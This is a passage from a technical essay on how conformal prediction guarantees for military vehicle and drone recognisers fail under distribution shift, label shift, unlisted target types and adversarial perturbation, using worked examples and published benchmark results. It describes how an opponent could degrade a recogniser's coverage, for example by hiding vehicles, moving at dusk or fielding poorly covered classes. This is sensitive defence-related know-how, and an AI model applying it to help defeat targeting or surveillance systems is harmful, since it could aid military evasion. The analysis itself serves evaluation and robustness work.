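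Suppose a share w of wartime signals use reserve modes, and the prediction sets contain the right label for a share c of those. If coverage of the other signals remains 90%, then

wartime coverage = 0.90 × (1 − w) + c × w.

If half the signals use reserve modes and the recogniser gets all of them wrong, 90% coverage on the other half gives 45% overall. Before the war, the developer doesn't know what share of signals will use reserve modes or how often the recogniser will get them right. Simulated waveforms could fill the gap in the calibration set, but the guarantee would then apply to the simulator's signals, which may differ from the opponent's real ones.

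A reserve mode loses much of its value once the other side has recorded and identified it, so its owner has a reason to save it for the start of a war or a major operation. At that point, the recogniser's users will have no labelled examples of it.

### How adaptation differs from drift

Weather can change the data as much as an opponent can, but unlike an opponent, it does not respond to a sensor's weaknesses. Haun first flew as an airborne controller over Kosovo on 30 March 1999, but could not conduct any strikes until 8 April because of cloud.

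Suppose a recogniser has 97% coverage in sunshine, 95% in haze, 94% in rain, 92% in snow and 72% at dusk. If the five conditions are equally common in both the calibration data and the field, average coverage is the promised 90%. If the opponent then notices that vehicles which move at dusk tend to survive, and moves them only at dusk, coverage falls to 72%, although every field image resembles some of the calibration images. Marginal coverage allows low coverage in one condition as long as that condition is rare enough, so an opponent can break the guarantee by making the condition more common.

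To do this, the opponent needs to know which vehicles get hit, but nothing about the classifier. The change doesn't have to be aimed at the classifier either. *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (Vivdych, 2026) describes the jet drones as a threat to the cheap layer of air defence that keeps the whole system affordable. Russia exploited a weakness in how Ukraine stopped drones, and as a side effect changed the data for anyone trying to recognise them.

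Natural drift and an opponent's adaptation can occur together. The clouds over Kosovo were natural, but the Serbs chose to move under them. Images from earlier cloudy days would have shown what cloud looks like, but not that military vehicles were now more likely to be moving beneath it. Seasonal drift repeats, so last winter's images can help with this winter's, but an opponent has good reason to abandon a tactic once the other side has learned to counter it.

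However, adapting has drawbacks that limit how far an opponent will go. A hidden tank is safer but fights less. Zhang and colleagues estimate that patches meant to fool high-flying sensors might have to be at least the size of football fields, too large for a moving vehicle. A developer therefore only has to worry about the worst change that is practical for the opponent, but has to guess what that is.

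## What if targets appear in different conditions?

An opponent can lower coverage without modifying its vehicles, for example by moving them only at dusk or hiding more of them.

### Hiding more of the vehicles

Targets appearing in different conditions are an example of pure covariate shift. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) defines this as drawing the calibration cases independently from p(x) p(y | x) and the new case independently from q(x) p(y | x). Prinster and colleagues point out that q cannot depend on the calibration data in this standard definition, which excludes an opponent who reacts to the calibrated system.

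Since p(y | x) stays the same, so does the chance that the prediction set for a given image contains the true label. Coverage after the shift is therefore the average of the old coverage for each kind of image, weighted by how often that kind now appears.

In an invented example, 80% of the vehicles in the calibration data stand in the open, and the prediction sets contain the true label for 97.5% of them. The other 20% are partly hidden by trees or buildings, and the sets contain the true label for only 60% of those. Average coverage is

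0.80 × 97.5% + 0.20 × 60% = 90%.

If the opponent now hides 80% of its vehicles, coverage becomes

0.20 × 97.5% + 0.80 × 60% = 67.5%.

Coverage falls by 3.75 percentage points for every additional ten percentage points of vehicles that are hidden. If the opponent hides all of them, coverage is 60%. Changing the mix alone can't lower it further, because overall coverage is an average across the groups and can't be lower than the coverage of the worst group.

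At a 90% coverage level, the marginal guarantee allows coverage as low as 50% for a group that makes up 20% of the calibration distribution, and zero coverage for a group that makes up 10% or less.

If the opponent can't make any kind of image more than B times as common, the miss rate can rise to at most B times its original value. In the example, the opponent made hidden vehicles four times as common, so the miss rate could have risen from 10% to at most 40%. It rose to 32.5%.

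The numbers in the example are not extreme. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a test in which a tenth of the samples came from a shifted distribution. The standard method's coverage was 90.0% overall, but 99.4% on easy cases and 46.5% on hard ones, so about 18% of the cases must have been hard. If an opponent raised that share to 80%, coverage would fall to about 57%.

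### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every image

A natural remedy is conditional coverage, which requires 90% coverage for each individual image instead of on average. An opponent would then gain nothing by choosing which images the system sees.

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proves that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every data distribution. The proof, a version of an earlier one by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, compares two distributions that cannot be told apart using the calibration data.

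Suppose a picture clearly shows a truck, and a second world is the same as the real one except that pictures almost identical to this one show tanks. Such pictures are so rare that a calibration set would almost never include one. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for every image must include "tank" in its prediction set for this picture at least 90% of the time in the second world. Its calibration data is practically the same in both worlds, so it must also include "tank" about 90% of the time in the real one. The same argument applies to every other label.

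The prediction set must therefore contain, on average, at least 90% of all possible labels. For the recogniser with four labels, that is an average of at least 3.6 labels, even for the clearest image. A method that ignored the image could do as well by returning all four labels nine times out of ten and an empty set otherwise. When the system predicts a number, such as the range to a vehicle, the interval must be infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

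The theorem does not apply to inputs that have a positive probability of recurring exactly. If a sensor has only ten possible readings, a developer can calibrate separately for each one. This does not help an image classifier, because two camera images are practically never identical. The theorem does not rule out that a good classifier happens to have 90% coverage in every condition the opponent can create, but a developer cannot prove this from calibration data without further assumptions.

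In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) asked whether a method could meet a weaker requirement, 90% coverage for every group above a minimum size, however the groups are defined. A crude way to do this is to raise the overall coverage target. If a method misses only 2% of all cases, it misses at most 10% of any group that makes up a fifth of them. For groups that make up a hundredth of the cases, the overall target would have to be 99.9%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this, and the resulting prediction sets are generally very large.

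These limits still stand. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) restates them, and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes the ways around them as partial. The most practical is to define the groups in advance and calibrate a separate threshold for each, which Vovk shows gives the usual guarantee within each group. With one threshold for vehicles in the open and a higher one for hidden vehicles, coverage would be at least 90% in both groups, and so at least 90% for any mix of the two. The opponent in the example could then hide any number of vehicles without pushing coverage below 90%, though the prediction sets would get larger.

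Calibrating each group separately requires enough calibration images in every group. At a 90% target, prediction sets for a group with fewer than nine calibration images must include every label. The 19-image calibration set from the earlier example would contain only about four hidden vehicles. The system also has to assign each new image to a group before identifying what it shows. Coverage can still vary within a group. If it averages 90% for hidden vehicles but is only 50% for those under bridges, an opponent can exploit the gap by parking there.

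### Measured losses

Tibshirani and colleagues isolated the effect of covariate shift in an experiment on 1,503 NASA measurements of the noise from airfoils, the cross-sections of wings. They predicted the sound level from five inputs, including the frequency and the angle of attack. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear model to a quarter of the data, calibrated it on another quarter and tested it on the remaining half. They then built a second test set by resampling the first, favoring points with a low frequency and a thick layer of slowed air along the airfoil's surface.

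With a target of 90%, average coverage was 90.2% on the first test set and 82.2% on the second. Every measurement in the second set also appeared in the first, so the sets differed only in how often each measurement appeared relative to the others. Coverage fell by eight points for the same reason as in the hidden-vehicle example.

Moving between image collections changes more than the conditions, but the loss of coverage can be much larger. In *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, Kasa and Taylor (2023) tested classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They set the threshold for 90% coverage on half of ImageNet's validation images, then applied the same threshold to the other half and to several variant collections. They repeated this for ten different splits. The table gives average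 coverage with the simple score (one minus the probability of the label) for two networks, ResNet-50 (a convolutional network designed in 2015) and ViT-B (a newer vision transformer).

| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Other half of the validation images | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| ImageNet-V2, a close replica of the original | 80.9% | 80.5% |
| ImageNet-R, renditions such as drawings and cartoons | 50.4% | 58.1% |
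| ImageNet-A, photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 2.9% | 48.6% |

ImageNet-V2 followed the original collection process as closely as possible, and coverage still fell by about nine points. A defence developer who collects a second set of images from the same area with the same sensor should perhaps expect some loss of coverage even if the opponent does nothing.

The ImageNet-A result is the most relevant to an opponent. The dataset consists of unaltered photographs that people can classify correctly, selected because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. This selection alone lowered coverage from 90% to 3%. A military opponent could do something similar by testing positions and backgrounds on a copy of the classifier. Without a copy, it could watch which vehicles get hit, though this would be slower and less precise.

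Coverage was only 3% partly because a network of the same design had chosen the images. Selection did not make such a low figure inevitable, because a misclassified image still counts as covered if the prediction set includes the true label as the network's second or third choice. This seldom happened. Coverage also fell to 48.6% for ViT-B, which played no part in choosing the photographs, and to 17.6% for ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50. An opponent who practises against a different classifier may therefore find many of the same weaknesses, especially if the two designs are similar.

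Poor viewing conditions reduced coverage by widely varying amounts. When Kasa and Taylor tested images with reduced contrast, ResNet-50's coverage was 80.8% at the mildest of five levels and 7.3% at the most severe. Changes in brightness did much less harm, and coverage was 75.6% at the most severe level. More accurate networks generally lost less coverage, so a better classifier offers some protection even though the guarantee does not depend on the classifier's quality.

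Newer studies also found that coverage falls below its target when conditions change. Correia and Louizos calibrated on 300 images for 90% coverage and tested 15 kinds of image corruption. Average coverage was 78.7% at the mildest level, 58.7% at the middle level and 29.8% at the most severe. On wildlife camera photographs, where the shift was natural, average coverage was 79.6%. *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2024) also found that ordinary conformal prediction consistently missed its coverage target on large shifted datasets, across several network designs.

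In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) tested three models that classify images by matching them with text descriptions (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP), using both the simple and the cumulative score. With the cumulative score, coverage fell only a few points below the promised 90%, to 87–89% on ImageNet-V2 and about 86% on a collection of sketches. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected for their difficulty, coverage was 65–82% with the cumulative score and 29–45% with the simple one. The choice of score made a bigger difference there than the choice of model, but no combination of the two reached 90%.

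Sharma and Dutta also tried a separate threshold for each category, calibrated on ordinary photographs. With a single threshold, 10–12% of categories had coverage below 70% on the sketches, and separate thresholds hardly changed that share. The thresholds that the categories needed for photographs were almost unrelated to those they needed for sketches. Separate thresholds protect against a change in the mix of known groups, but not against a change in how members of a group look.

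The developers also could not have predicted which categories would lose coverage on the sketches, because accuracy, confidence and coverage on ordinary photographs barely correlated with those losses. If the same is true of vehicles, a developer who looks for the worst group in the calibration data may identify the wrong one.

### One shift, eight different losses

How much coverage is lost depends on the task as well as the shift. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied eight classification tasks on the same supply-chain records, such as predicting an order's payment terms or shipping point. Lee trained 50 models for each task on records from before February 2020. Lee then calibrated them on part of the data from February to July 2020, the onset of the COVID-19 pandemic, and tested them on later records. The target coverage was 90%.

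| Task | Coverage before the shift | Coverage after | Loss in points | Share of the top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | 54.2% |
| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 50.7% |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 47.3% |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 48.8% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | 28.9% |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 23.9% |
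| Delivery terms, per order | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | 23.7% |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 42.6% |

When only records from 2018 and 2019 were compared, no task lost more than two points, so the ordinary passage of time does not explain the large losses. But the pandemic probably changed p(y | x) as well as the distribution of x. A company may have given different payment terms to an order that looked the same as one from before the pandemic. Lee's experiment does not separate the effect of this change from the effect of covariate shift.

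Lee's explanation is that the worst-hit models relied too heavily on a single feature. The last column of the table shows the top feature's share of each model's total feature importance, measured with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. In the shipping-condition and sales-group tasks, the top feature was the sales document number. Only about 2% of the document numbers in the training and test records appeared in both. The models had learned to use a feature whose values were almost all new in the test records, and they made confident but wrong predictions.

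Across the eight tasks, the rank correlation between this share and the loss of coverage was 0.83. Lee suggests treating a share above 40% as a warning sign, and a developer can calculate the share before deployment. An image classifier might have a similar weakness if, for example, it recognised tanks mainly by the tracks they leave in the mud.

The evidence is limited to eight tasks, and the number of possible labels also correlated with the losses (0.74). Neither factor remained statistically significant when Lee controlled for the other. The sales office model exceeded the 40% limit but lost almost no coverage, perhaps because another important feature kept most of its values. The shipping-point average is also misleading, because most of the 50 models lost little coverage and a few lost a lot.

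Lee fixed the 40% limit on the first eight tasks, then added eight data sets from other fields. The correlation across all 16 tasks was 0.85. One addition, a model of forest types tested in a new area, supports the explanation well. Its top-feature share was 49.8%, and it lost 81.8 points. However, four of the eight additions involved no real shift. They had low shares and would have kept their coverage anyway, so they inflate the correlation. The limit also gave a false alarm on a ninth data set, which had only three labels.

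The measure also worked only for gradient-boosted trees, a type of model common for tabular data. For a neural network, the correlation was 0.43 and not significant. Lee's results are good evidence that the same shift can ruin one system but not another, but they don't give developers of image classifiers a way to tell which systems a shift will ruin.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani and colleagues showed that the guarantee can survive covariate shift if the developer counts each calibration case according to how likely it is in the field. The weight of a case is

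w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

its probability in the field divided by its probability in the calibration data. In the hidden-vehicle example, an image of a hidden vehicle gets a weight of 0.80/0.20 = 4, and an image of a vehicle in the open gets 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. One hidden vehicle therefore counts as much as 16 in the open.

The developer sorts the calibration scores as usual and adds up their weights, starting from the smallest score. The threshold is the score at which the sum reaches 90% of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new case, which the method treats as having an infinitely high score because its true label is unknown. When all weights are equal, this gives the ordinary threshold. In the example, the threshold rises and average coverage in the field returns to at least 90%. Coverage might be 99% for vehicles in the open and 88% for hidden ones.

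On the shifted airfoil data, the correct weights raised average coverage from 82.2% to 90.8%. But coverage varied more between trials, because reweighting makes a calibration set behave like a smaller one. A common estimate of the effective size is the squared sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. For a calibration set of 800 vehicles in the open and 200 hidden ones, this gives about 308 cases instead of 1,000.

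With the 19-image calibration set, the method would be valid but not very useful. If 15 of the images show vehicles in the open and four show hidden ones, their total weight is 19.75. A new image of a hidden vehicle adds a weight of 4, or 17% of the new total. Because this share alone exceeds the tolerated 10%, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every label.

Reweighting requires the developer to know the ratio w(x) up to a constant factor. It also requires that any input the system may see in the field had some chance of appearing in the calibration data.

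A developer who doesn't know the ratio can try to estimate it from unlabelled field data. Tibshirani and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell calibration inputs from field inputs and used its odds as weights. If the classifier gives an input a 75% chance of coming from the field, the odds are three to one and the weight is 3. On the airfoil data, this worked as well as the true weights, with average coverage of 91.0%. But those data had only five variables per input, and they had created the shift with a simple formula.

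Reweighting worked less well on images. When Correia and Louizos estimated the ratio from 300 unlabelled field images, coverage on the wildlife photographs rose only from 79.6% to 80.3%. For the most severe image corruptions, it rose from 29.8% to 48.2%, still far below the 90% target. If the two sets of images are very different, the second classifier can separate them almost perfectly, and its odds are then a poor guide to which calibration images should get more weight. Li reports that reweighting also failed on network traffic that attackers had altered.

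The task is easier if the developer knows what has changed. Tibshirani and colleagues note that if a shift acts only through one simple variable, the ratio for that variable is enough. If the opponent has changed only how many vehicles it hides, the developer needs the old and new shares of hidden vehicles rather than a comparison of whole images. But the new share is hard to measure, because a surveillance system is most likely to overlook the hidden vehicles. An analyst who counts only the vehicles the system finds would underestimate the share and set the threshold too low.

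No estimate can make up for a lack of overlap. If no calibration image shows a netted vehicle, the true weight of such an image would be infinite, and the only safe prediction set would contain every label. Even in the airfoil experiment, one method of estimating the ratio produced infinite weights for about 2% of cases. Tibshirani and colleagues capped them, which solved the numerical problem, but capped weights are not the true ratio that the guarantee requires.

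Reweighting can also fail when there is plenty of overlap, if p(y | x) has changed. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) considers changes in sensing conditions that alter how each class looks. Weights based on the images alone are not generally enough to correct for such changes. In the paper's tests with added noise and a coverage target of 80%, uncorrected coverage fell to 24% on handwritten digits and 30% on small photographs of ten kinds of object.

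Siahkali and colleagues' alternative recalibrates on unlabelled field images, using the classifier's predictions as labels where it is confident and random labels where it is not. They prove a minimum coverage for the method, but that minimum falls as the shift grows and as the classifier makes more errors. Under the strongest noise, the method raised coverage to 53% for the digits and 78% for the photographs. Calibrating on labelled field images restored coverage to 80% for both, but the prediction sets contained more than five of the ten possible labels on average.

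## What if the mix of targets changes?

An opponent can also lower coverage by changing the mix of vehicles it sends, even if each type looks exactly as it did in the calibration data. This is label shift, in which the class proportions change from p(y) to q(y) but p(x | y) stays the same.

### Coverage as an average over classes

Class-conditional coverage is the coverage among cases of one true class. Label shift leaves it unchanged for a given threshold, because a tank in the field still looks like a tank in the calibration data and gets similar scores. Overall coverage is the average of these class figures, weighted by the new proportions:

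coverage after the shift = sum over all classes of q(y) × (coverage of class y).

Suppose a recogniser has the following coverage for three types of vehicle.

| Vehicle | Coverage within the class | Share of calibration data | Share in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 96% | 50% | 25% |
| Truck | 94% | 40% | 25% |
| Rocket launcher | 44% | 10% | 50% |

In the calibration mix, average coverage is

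0.50 × 96% + 0.40 × 94% + 0.10 × 44% = 90%.

In the field it is

0.25 × 96% + 0.25 × 94% + 0.50 × 44% = 69.5%.

Coverage would fall to 44% if the opponent sent only launchers, the lowest this kind of shift can make it, and rise to 96% if it sent only tanks. The mix matters only because coverage differs between classes. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* that if a classifier can separate the classes almost perfectly, coverage should hardly suffer, however the proportions change.

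### Why rare classes do badly

A classifier's probabilities reflect how common each class was in training. Suppose an image fits a tank and a rocket launcher equally well and fits no other class. If the training data contained five tanks for every launcher, a well-calibrated classifier gives "tank" a probability of 0.83 and "launcher" 0.17. The launcher's score is 0.83, which is above the threshold of 0.72 from the 19-image example, so the prediction set contains only "tank".

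In the new mix, with two launchers for every tank, the correct probability of a launcher is 0.67. Podkopaev and Ramdas give a formula that corrects the old probabilities by multiplying each label's probability by q(y)/p(y) and rescaling the results to add up to one. The classifier keeps using the old proportions until someone applies this correction.

A single threshold does little to ensure coverage for a rare class. Only a tenth of the calibration scores come from launchers, so the threshold depends mostly on the scores from tanks and trucks.

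Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, observed this on photographs of plants, where their classifier consistently gave rare species probabilities near zero. They also describe how the problem can reinforce itself. If the classifier favours a common species over a similar rare one, users confirm the common name, and their answers become training data. The same could happen when analysts label vehicles with the help of a recogniser.

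Rare classes don't always do this badly. Ding and colleagues found that only 5.8% of the 8,142 species in the iNaturalist dataset had coverage below 50%. A rare vehicle with a distinctive shape may be easy to recognise.

A type of target that is rare in the calibration data need not be rare in the opponent's army. The opponent may be hiding it, saving it for an offensive or only starting to build it. These are also reasons to expect more of them once fighting starts, so an opponent may field the worst-covered classes without knowing anything about the recogniser. Russia, for example, switched to jet-powered Shaheds for reasons unrelated to any classifier.

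### Measured losses

Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated label shift alone, with three overlapping classes whose proportions changed from 10%, 60% and 30% in the calibration data to 30%, 20% and 50% in the test data. The classifier was the best possible for the original mix, so poor training could not explain any loss of coverage. Over 1,000 runs, uncorrected prediction sets fell short of the coverage target, while sets that accounted for the new proportions reached it. Because no class became more than three times as common, coverage could not fall below 70% at a 90% target.

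They found the same pattern with a neural network that graded white wines into three quality levels, whose proportions changed from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) reports a significant loss when the label is a number rather than a class, again over 1,000 repeated experiments.

Larger image collections show how far coverage can differ between classes before any shift. Kasa and Taylor used PlantNet-300k, a collection of photographs of 1,081 plant species. The rarest 80% of species account for 11% of the images. They calibrated on 31,118 images and tested on another 31,118, with a coverage target of 90%. The table gives results for a ResNet-152 network with the two scores described earlier.

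| Score | Overall coverage | Average class coverage | Species below 90% | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 89.9% | 50.5% | 774 (72%) | 1.46 |
| Cumulative | 90.0% | 64.8% | 617 (57%) | 3.67 |

Average class coverage counts every species equally, so it is also what overall coverage would be if all species became equally common but each still looked the same. With the simple score, that label shift alone would cut coverage from 89.9% to 50.5%.

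The count of species below 90% is less reliable because many species have only a few test images. If a species has nine images, one miss lowers its measured coverage to 89%, so a species with a true coverage of 90% would fall short about 61% of the time. The average of 50.5% does not have this problem because chance errors for individual species largely cancel out.

Ding and colleagues later repeated the test with a ResNet-50 and got a similar result. Overall coverage was 90.7%, but average class coverage was 52.5%, and 421 of the 1,081 species had coverage below 50%.

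### A separate threshold for each class

The standard response is to calibrate a separate threshold for each class, much like the separate thresholds for hidden vehicles and those in the open. For a new image, "tank" enters the prediction set if its score is at or below the tank threshold. The system checks every label against its own threshold in this way, so here it does not have to sort the image into a group first.

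This method works for any change in proportions as long as each class still looks the same as it did in calibration. A new tank's score is then exchangeable with the calibration tanks' scores, regardless of how many tanks the opponent sends. Coverage is therefore at least 90% within every class, and so for any mix. The opponent in the example could send only launchers, and coverage would still be at least 90% even if the developer didn't know about the change.

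Calibrating each class separately requires more calibration data and produces larger prediction sets. Each class needs at least nine calibration examples for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%. With fewer, the class's threshold is infinite, so its label appears in every prediction set.

With nine examples, the threshold is valid but unstable. It is the highest of the nine scores, and the class's long-run coverage has a standard deviation of nine percentage points across calibration sets. Coverage is below 80% for about 13% of these sets. With 99 examples, the standard deviation is three points.

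Having several classes also makes it more likely that at least one has an unlucky threshold. If each of three classes has 19 examples, there is a 23% chance that coverage is below 80% for at least one of them. An opponent who found out which class that was could field mostly that one. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter method that protects all classes at once with a chosen confidence. At 95% confidence and a 90% coverage target, with 60 classes, it needs 74 examples per class to make every threshold finite. The paper's formula gives 46 per class for three classes.

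The stricter method also produces larger sets. In a test with 60 kinds of human action, its sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary per-class thresholds when each class had 79 examples, and 2.25 times as large when each had 149.

Collecting enough examples of rare classes can be the hardest part. If one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher, a developer has to label about 99,000 randomly chosen vehicles to get 99 launchers. Han and colleagues simulated 345 classes that each needed 91 examples, with the most common classes ten times as frequent as the rarest. They used 31,395 labelled cases, which would have been enough if all the classes were equally common, but on average 59% of the thresholds were still infinite.

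The sets grow because the threshold for a poorly recognised class has to rise. To lift launcher coverage from 44% to 90%, the developer might have to include "launcher" whenever the classifier gives it a probability of at least 5%. The label would then also appear in the sets for many pictures of tanks and trucks. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) notes that per-class thresholds are very noisy for classes with few samples and often make the sets too large.

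On PlantNet-300k the effect was extreme. Ding and colleagues compared four methods at a 90% target:

| Method | Species with coverage below 50% | Average class coverage | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 421 | 52.5% | 1.57 |
| One threshold, with a score adjusted for rarity | 180 | 75.5% | 2.57 |
| A blend of the single and per-class thresholds | about 106 | 85.6% | 7.58 |
| Per-class thresholds | 0 | 97.6% | 780 |

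A list of 780 species is too long to help someone identify a plant. The adjusted score divides each label's probability by the class's share of the training data. In the ambiguous image above, "tank" and "launcher" would then score about the same, since 0.83/0.50 and 0.17/0.10 are both about 1.7. A developer can also give extra weight to classes that matter more. When Ding and colleagues did this for 33 at-risk species, coverage of those species rose and the sets grew only a little.

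These compromises have weaker guarantees. The adjusted score guarantees coverage only for the calibration mix. The blend's proven minimum for that mix is 80% instead of 90%, although its coverage came close to 90% in practice. Neither guarantees coverage for a mix that an opponent chooses.

Kasa and Taylor also tried per-class thresholds on PlantNet-300k, with a very different outcome. With the simple score and the ResNet-152, the sets had only 12.7 labels on average, but 43% of species still had coverage below 90%. They attribute this to the small numbers of calibration and test images per species. The guarantee also requires every set to include all species with fewer than nine calibration images. Hundreds of species are that rare, so sets averaging 12.7 labels cannot have included them all.

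For a vehicle recogniser with a handful of classes, per-class thresholds look much more practical. In the three-class simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that with about 350 calibration cases, these thresholds gave sets of about the same average size as those from a correction based on the true new proportions. With about 100 cases, the per-class sets could be larger.

### Estimating the new mix

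If some classes have too few examples to set their own thresholds, a developer can reweight the calibration cases instead. The method resembles the correction for covariate shift, but the weight q(y)/p(y) depends on the class rather than the image. In the example, each tank gets a weight of 0.5, each truck 0.625 and each launcher 5. The developer has to estimate only one number per class, which Podkopaev and Ramdas consider easier than estimating a ratio for every possible image.

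The developer can estimate the new proportions without labelled field data. Suppose tests show that the classifier labels 60% of launchers and 10% of tanks as "launcher", and there are no other vehicles. If it labels 40% of the field images as "launcher", the true share s of launchers solves

0.60 × s + 0.10 × (1 − s) = 0.40,

so s is 60%. With more classes, the same reasoning gives one equation per label.

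Small samples make the estimate unreliable. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, show that with 100 labelled cases and 100 unlabelled ones, weighted prediction sets had coverage significantly below 90%, even though the estimated weights were right on average. In a test on news articles with images, coverage also fell short when the change in proportions was extreme. To fix this, they calculate a range of plausible weights and use the highest threshold any of them gives. This kept coverage above 90% but made the sets larger.

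### When the vehicles change as well

Both remedies assume that each class looks the same as before, and an opponent can break that assumption while changing the mix. Suppose the launchers now carry nets, so the classifier recognises only 30% of launchers instead of 60%. If launchers still make up 60% of the vehicles, the classifier labels 22% of the images "launcher". The equation then gives a launcher share of 24%, so the developer would set the threshold for the wrong mix.

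Li and colleagues found a similar problem without an opponent. They calibrated on road images from Singapore and tested on images from Boston. Even when they weighted by the true class proportions, coverage stayed below 90%, and they suspect that the objects looked different in the two cities. Their more cautious method exceeded 90%, but only because its allowance for estimation error happened to cover some of the other change. That allowance shrinks as the developer collects more data.

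Per-class thresholds have the same weakness, as Sharma and Dutta found with sketches. Han and colleagues calibrated a human-action recogniser on one set of recordings and tested it on another, made with different sensors. Across the five actions tested, a single threshold gave coverage of 50.1% overall and zero for the worst action. Separate thresholds for each action gave 49.4% overall and 0.1% for the worst action.

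On other shifts, separate thresholds helped some categories. When Han and colleagues degraded a set of small photographs in 100 categories, separate thresholds raised coverage of the worst category from 38.7% to 66.9% but lowered overall coverage from 83.8% to 82.4%. In a move from sketches to photographs, they raised coverage of the worst category from 45.6% to 61.7%, but average coverage of the weakest tenth of categories fell from 86.9% to 78.0% and the prediction sets almost tripled in size. Han and colleagues found nothing in the original thresholds that a developer could have used to predict which outcome to expect.

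### Types outside the label list

An opponent may also field something the recogniser has no label for, such as a new vehicle or an unlisted decoy. Every such case is a miss, however large the prediction set. If such types make up a share u of the cases and coverage of the listed types stays at 90%,

overall coverage = (1 − u) × 90%.

If unlisted types make up 15% of cases (u = 15%), coverage falls to 76.5%, even if nothing else changes. Overall coverage then can't exceed 85%, however high the threshold. Once unlisted types make up more than 10% of cases, no threshold can restore 90% coverage.

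Reweighting also fails when a class of target is missing from the calibration data, because there are no examples to reweight. The same problem arises with netted vehicles that appear in no calibration image. Podkopaev and Ramdas say that proper reasoning about a missing class is impossible.

If a type is on the list but has no calibration examples, per-class calibration includes its label in every prediction set, which preserves the guarantee. In the PlantNet test by Ding and colleagues, 105 species had no calibration examples. A developer who has heard of a new launcher could likewise add its name to every set, but an analyst would learn nothing from a label that appears on every image.

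Another option is to let the system answer "unknown". The simplest rule is to treat an empty prediction set as a sign of an unlisted type. Podkopaev and Ramdas liken per-class thresholds to running a separate statistical test for each label, so an empty set means that the image failed every test. This rule limits false alarms because a listed vehicle can get an empty set only if the set misses its true label, which happens at most 10% of the time for each class whose appearance hasn't changed.

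Conformal prediction gives no matching limit on how many unlisted vehicles go undetected. The calibration set contains none of them, so it provides no information about their scores. A classifier's probabilities must also add up to one, even for a vehicle it has never seen. With four labels, at least one always gets 0.25 or more, so with the simple score and a threshold of 0.75 or higher, the set is never empty. The classifier may well label a new launcher built on a truck chassis "truck" with high confidence.

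The choice of score can make empty sets even less informative. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a randomized version of the cumulative score. At a 95% target, an ideal classifier that is 99% sure of a label would still return an empty set about 4% of the time by chance. They also describe a variant that avoids these empty sets by always including the most likely label, but it gives every unlisted vehicle at least one listed label.

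A separate detector could reject images that look unlike anything in the calibration data. The developer can use the usual rank formula to limit how many ordinary vehicles the detector rejects, but the formula can't guarantee how many new ones the detector catches. The detector may catch a vehicle with an unusual shape, but it will do little against a good decoy, which is designed to resemble a listed vehicle.

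Suppose the detector labels 60% of vehicles of unlisted types "unknown", and this counts as a correct answer even though it doesn't tell the analyst what the vehicle is. If unlisted types make up 15% of cases, overall coverage rises from 76.5% to 85.5%. But if the detector also rejects enough correctly covered vehicles to lower coverage of the listed types from 90% to 85%, overall coverage is only about 81%.

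The developer can't measure the 60% without examples of the new type. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* proposes training a second model on a small labelled sample from the field to predict where the classifier will be wrong. Such a model might learn to predict that "truck" is wrong for the new launcher, but only after someone has identified several of these launchers. By then the developer can also start adding the launcher to the label list, though it needs at least nine calibration images to have a finite threshold at 90%.

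## What if inputs are altered to mislead the classifier?

When an opponent moves its vehicles into the shade or sends different ones, the sensor still records what is there. The opponent can also alter the input so that the classifier errs while the true label stays the same, which is called an adversarial perturbation. On an image, this may be a change to every pixel that is too small for a person to notice, or a visible printed patch.

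### How an attack lowers coverage

An attack raises the true label's score, which for the simple score means lowering the probability that the classifier gives the true label. The attack reduces coverage only in cases where the clean score was below the threshold by less than the amount the attack adds to the score.

Suppose 90% of clean scores are at or below the threshold of 0.70, and 35% of all clean scores are between 0.40 and 0.70. If an attack raises every score by 0.30, up to the maximum of 1, those 35% move above the threshold and coverage falls from 90% to 55%.

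Li's identity for the loss puts this into a formula. Let S be the clean score of the true label, q the threshold and G the largest rise the attacker can cause in that case. Against the worst possible attacker,

coverage lost = P(q − G < S ≤ q).

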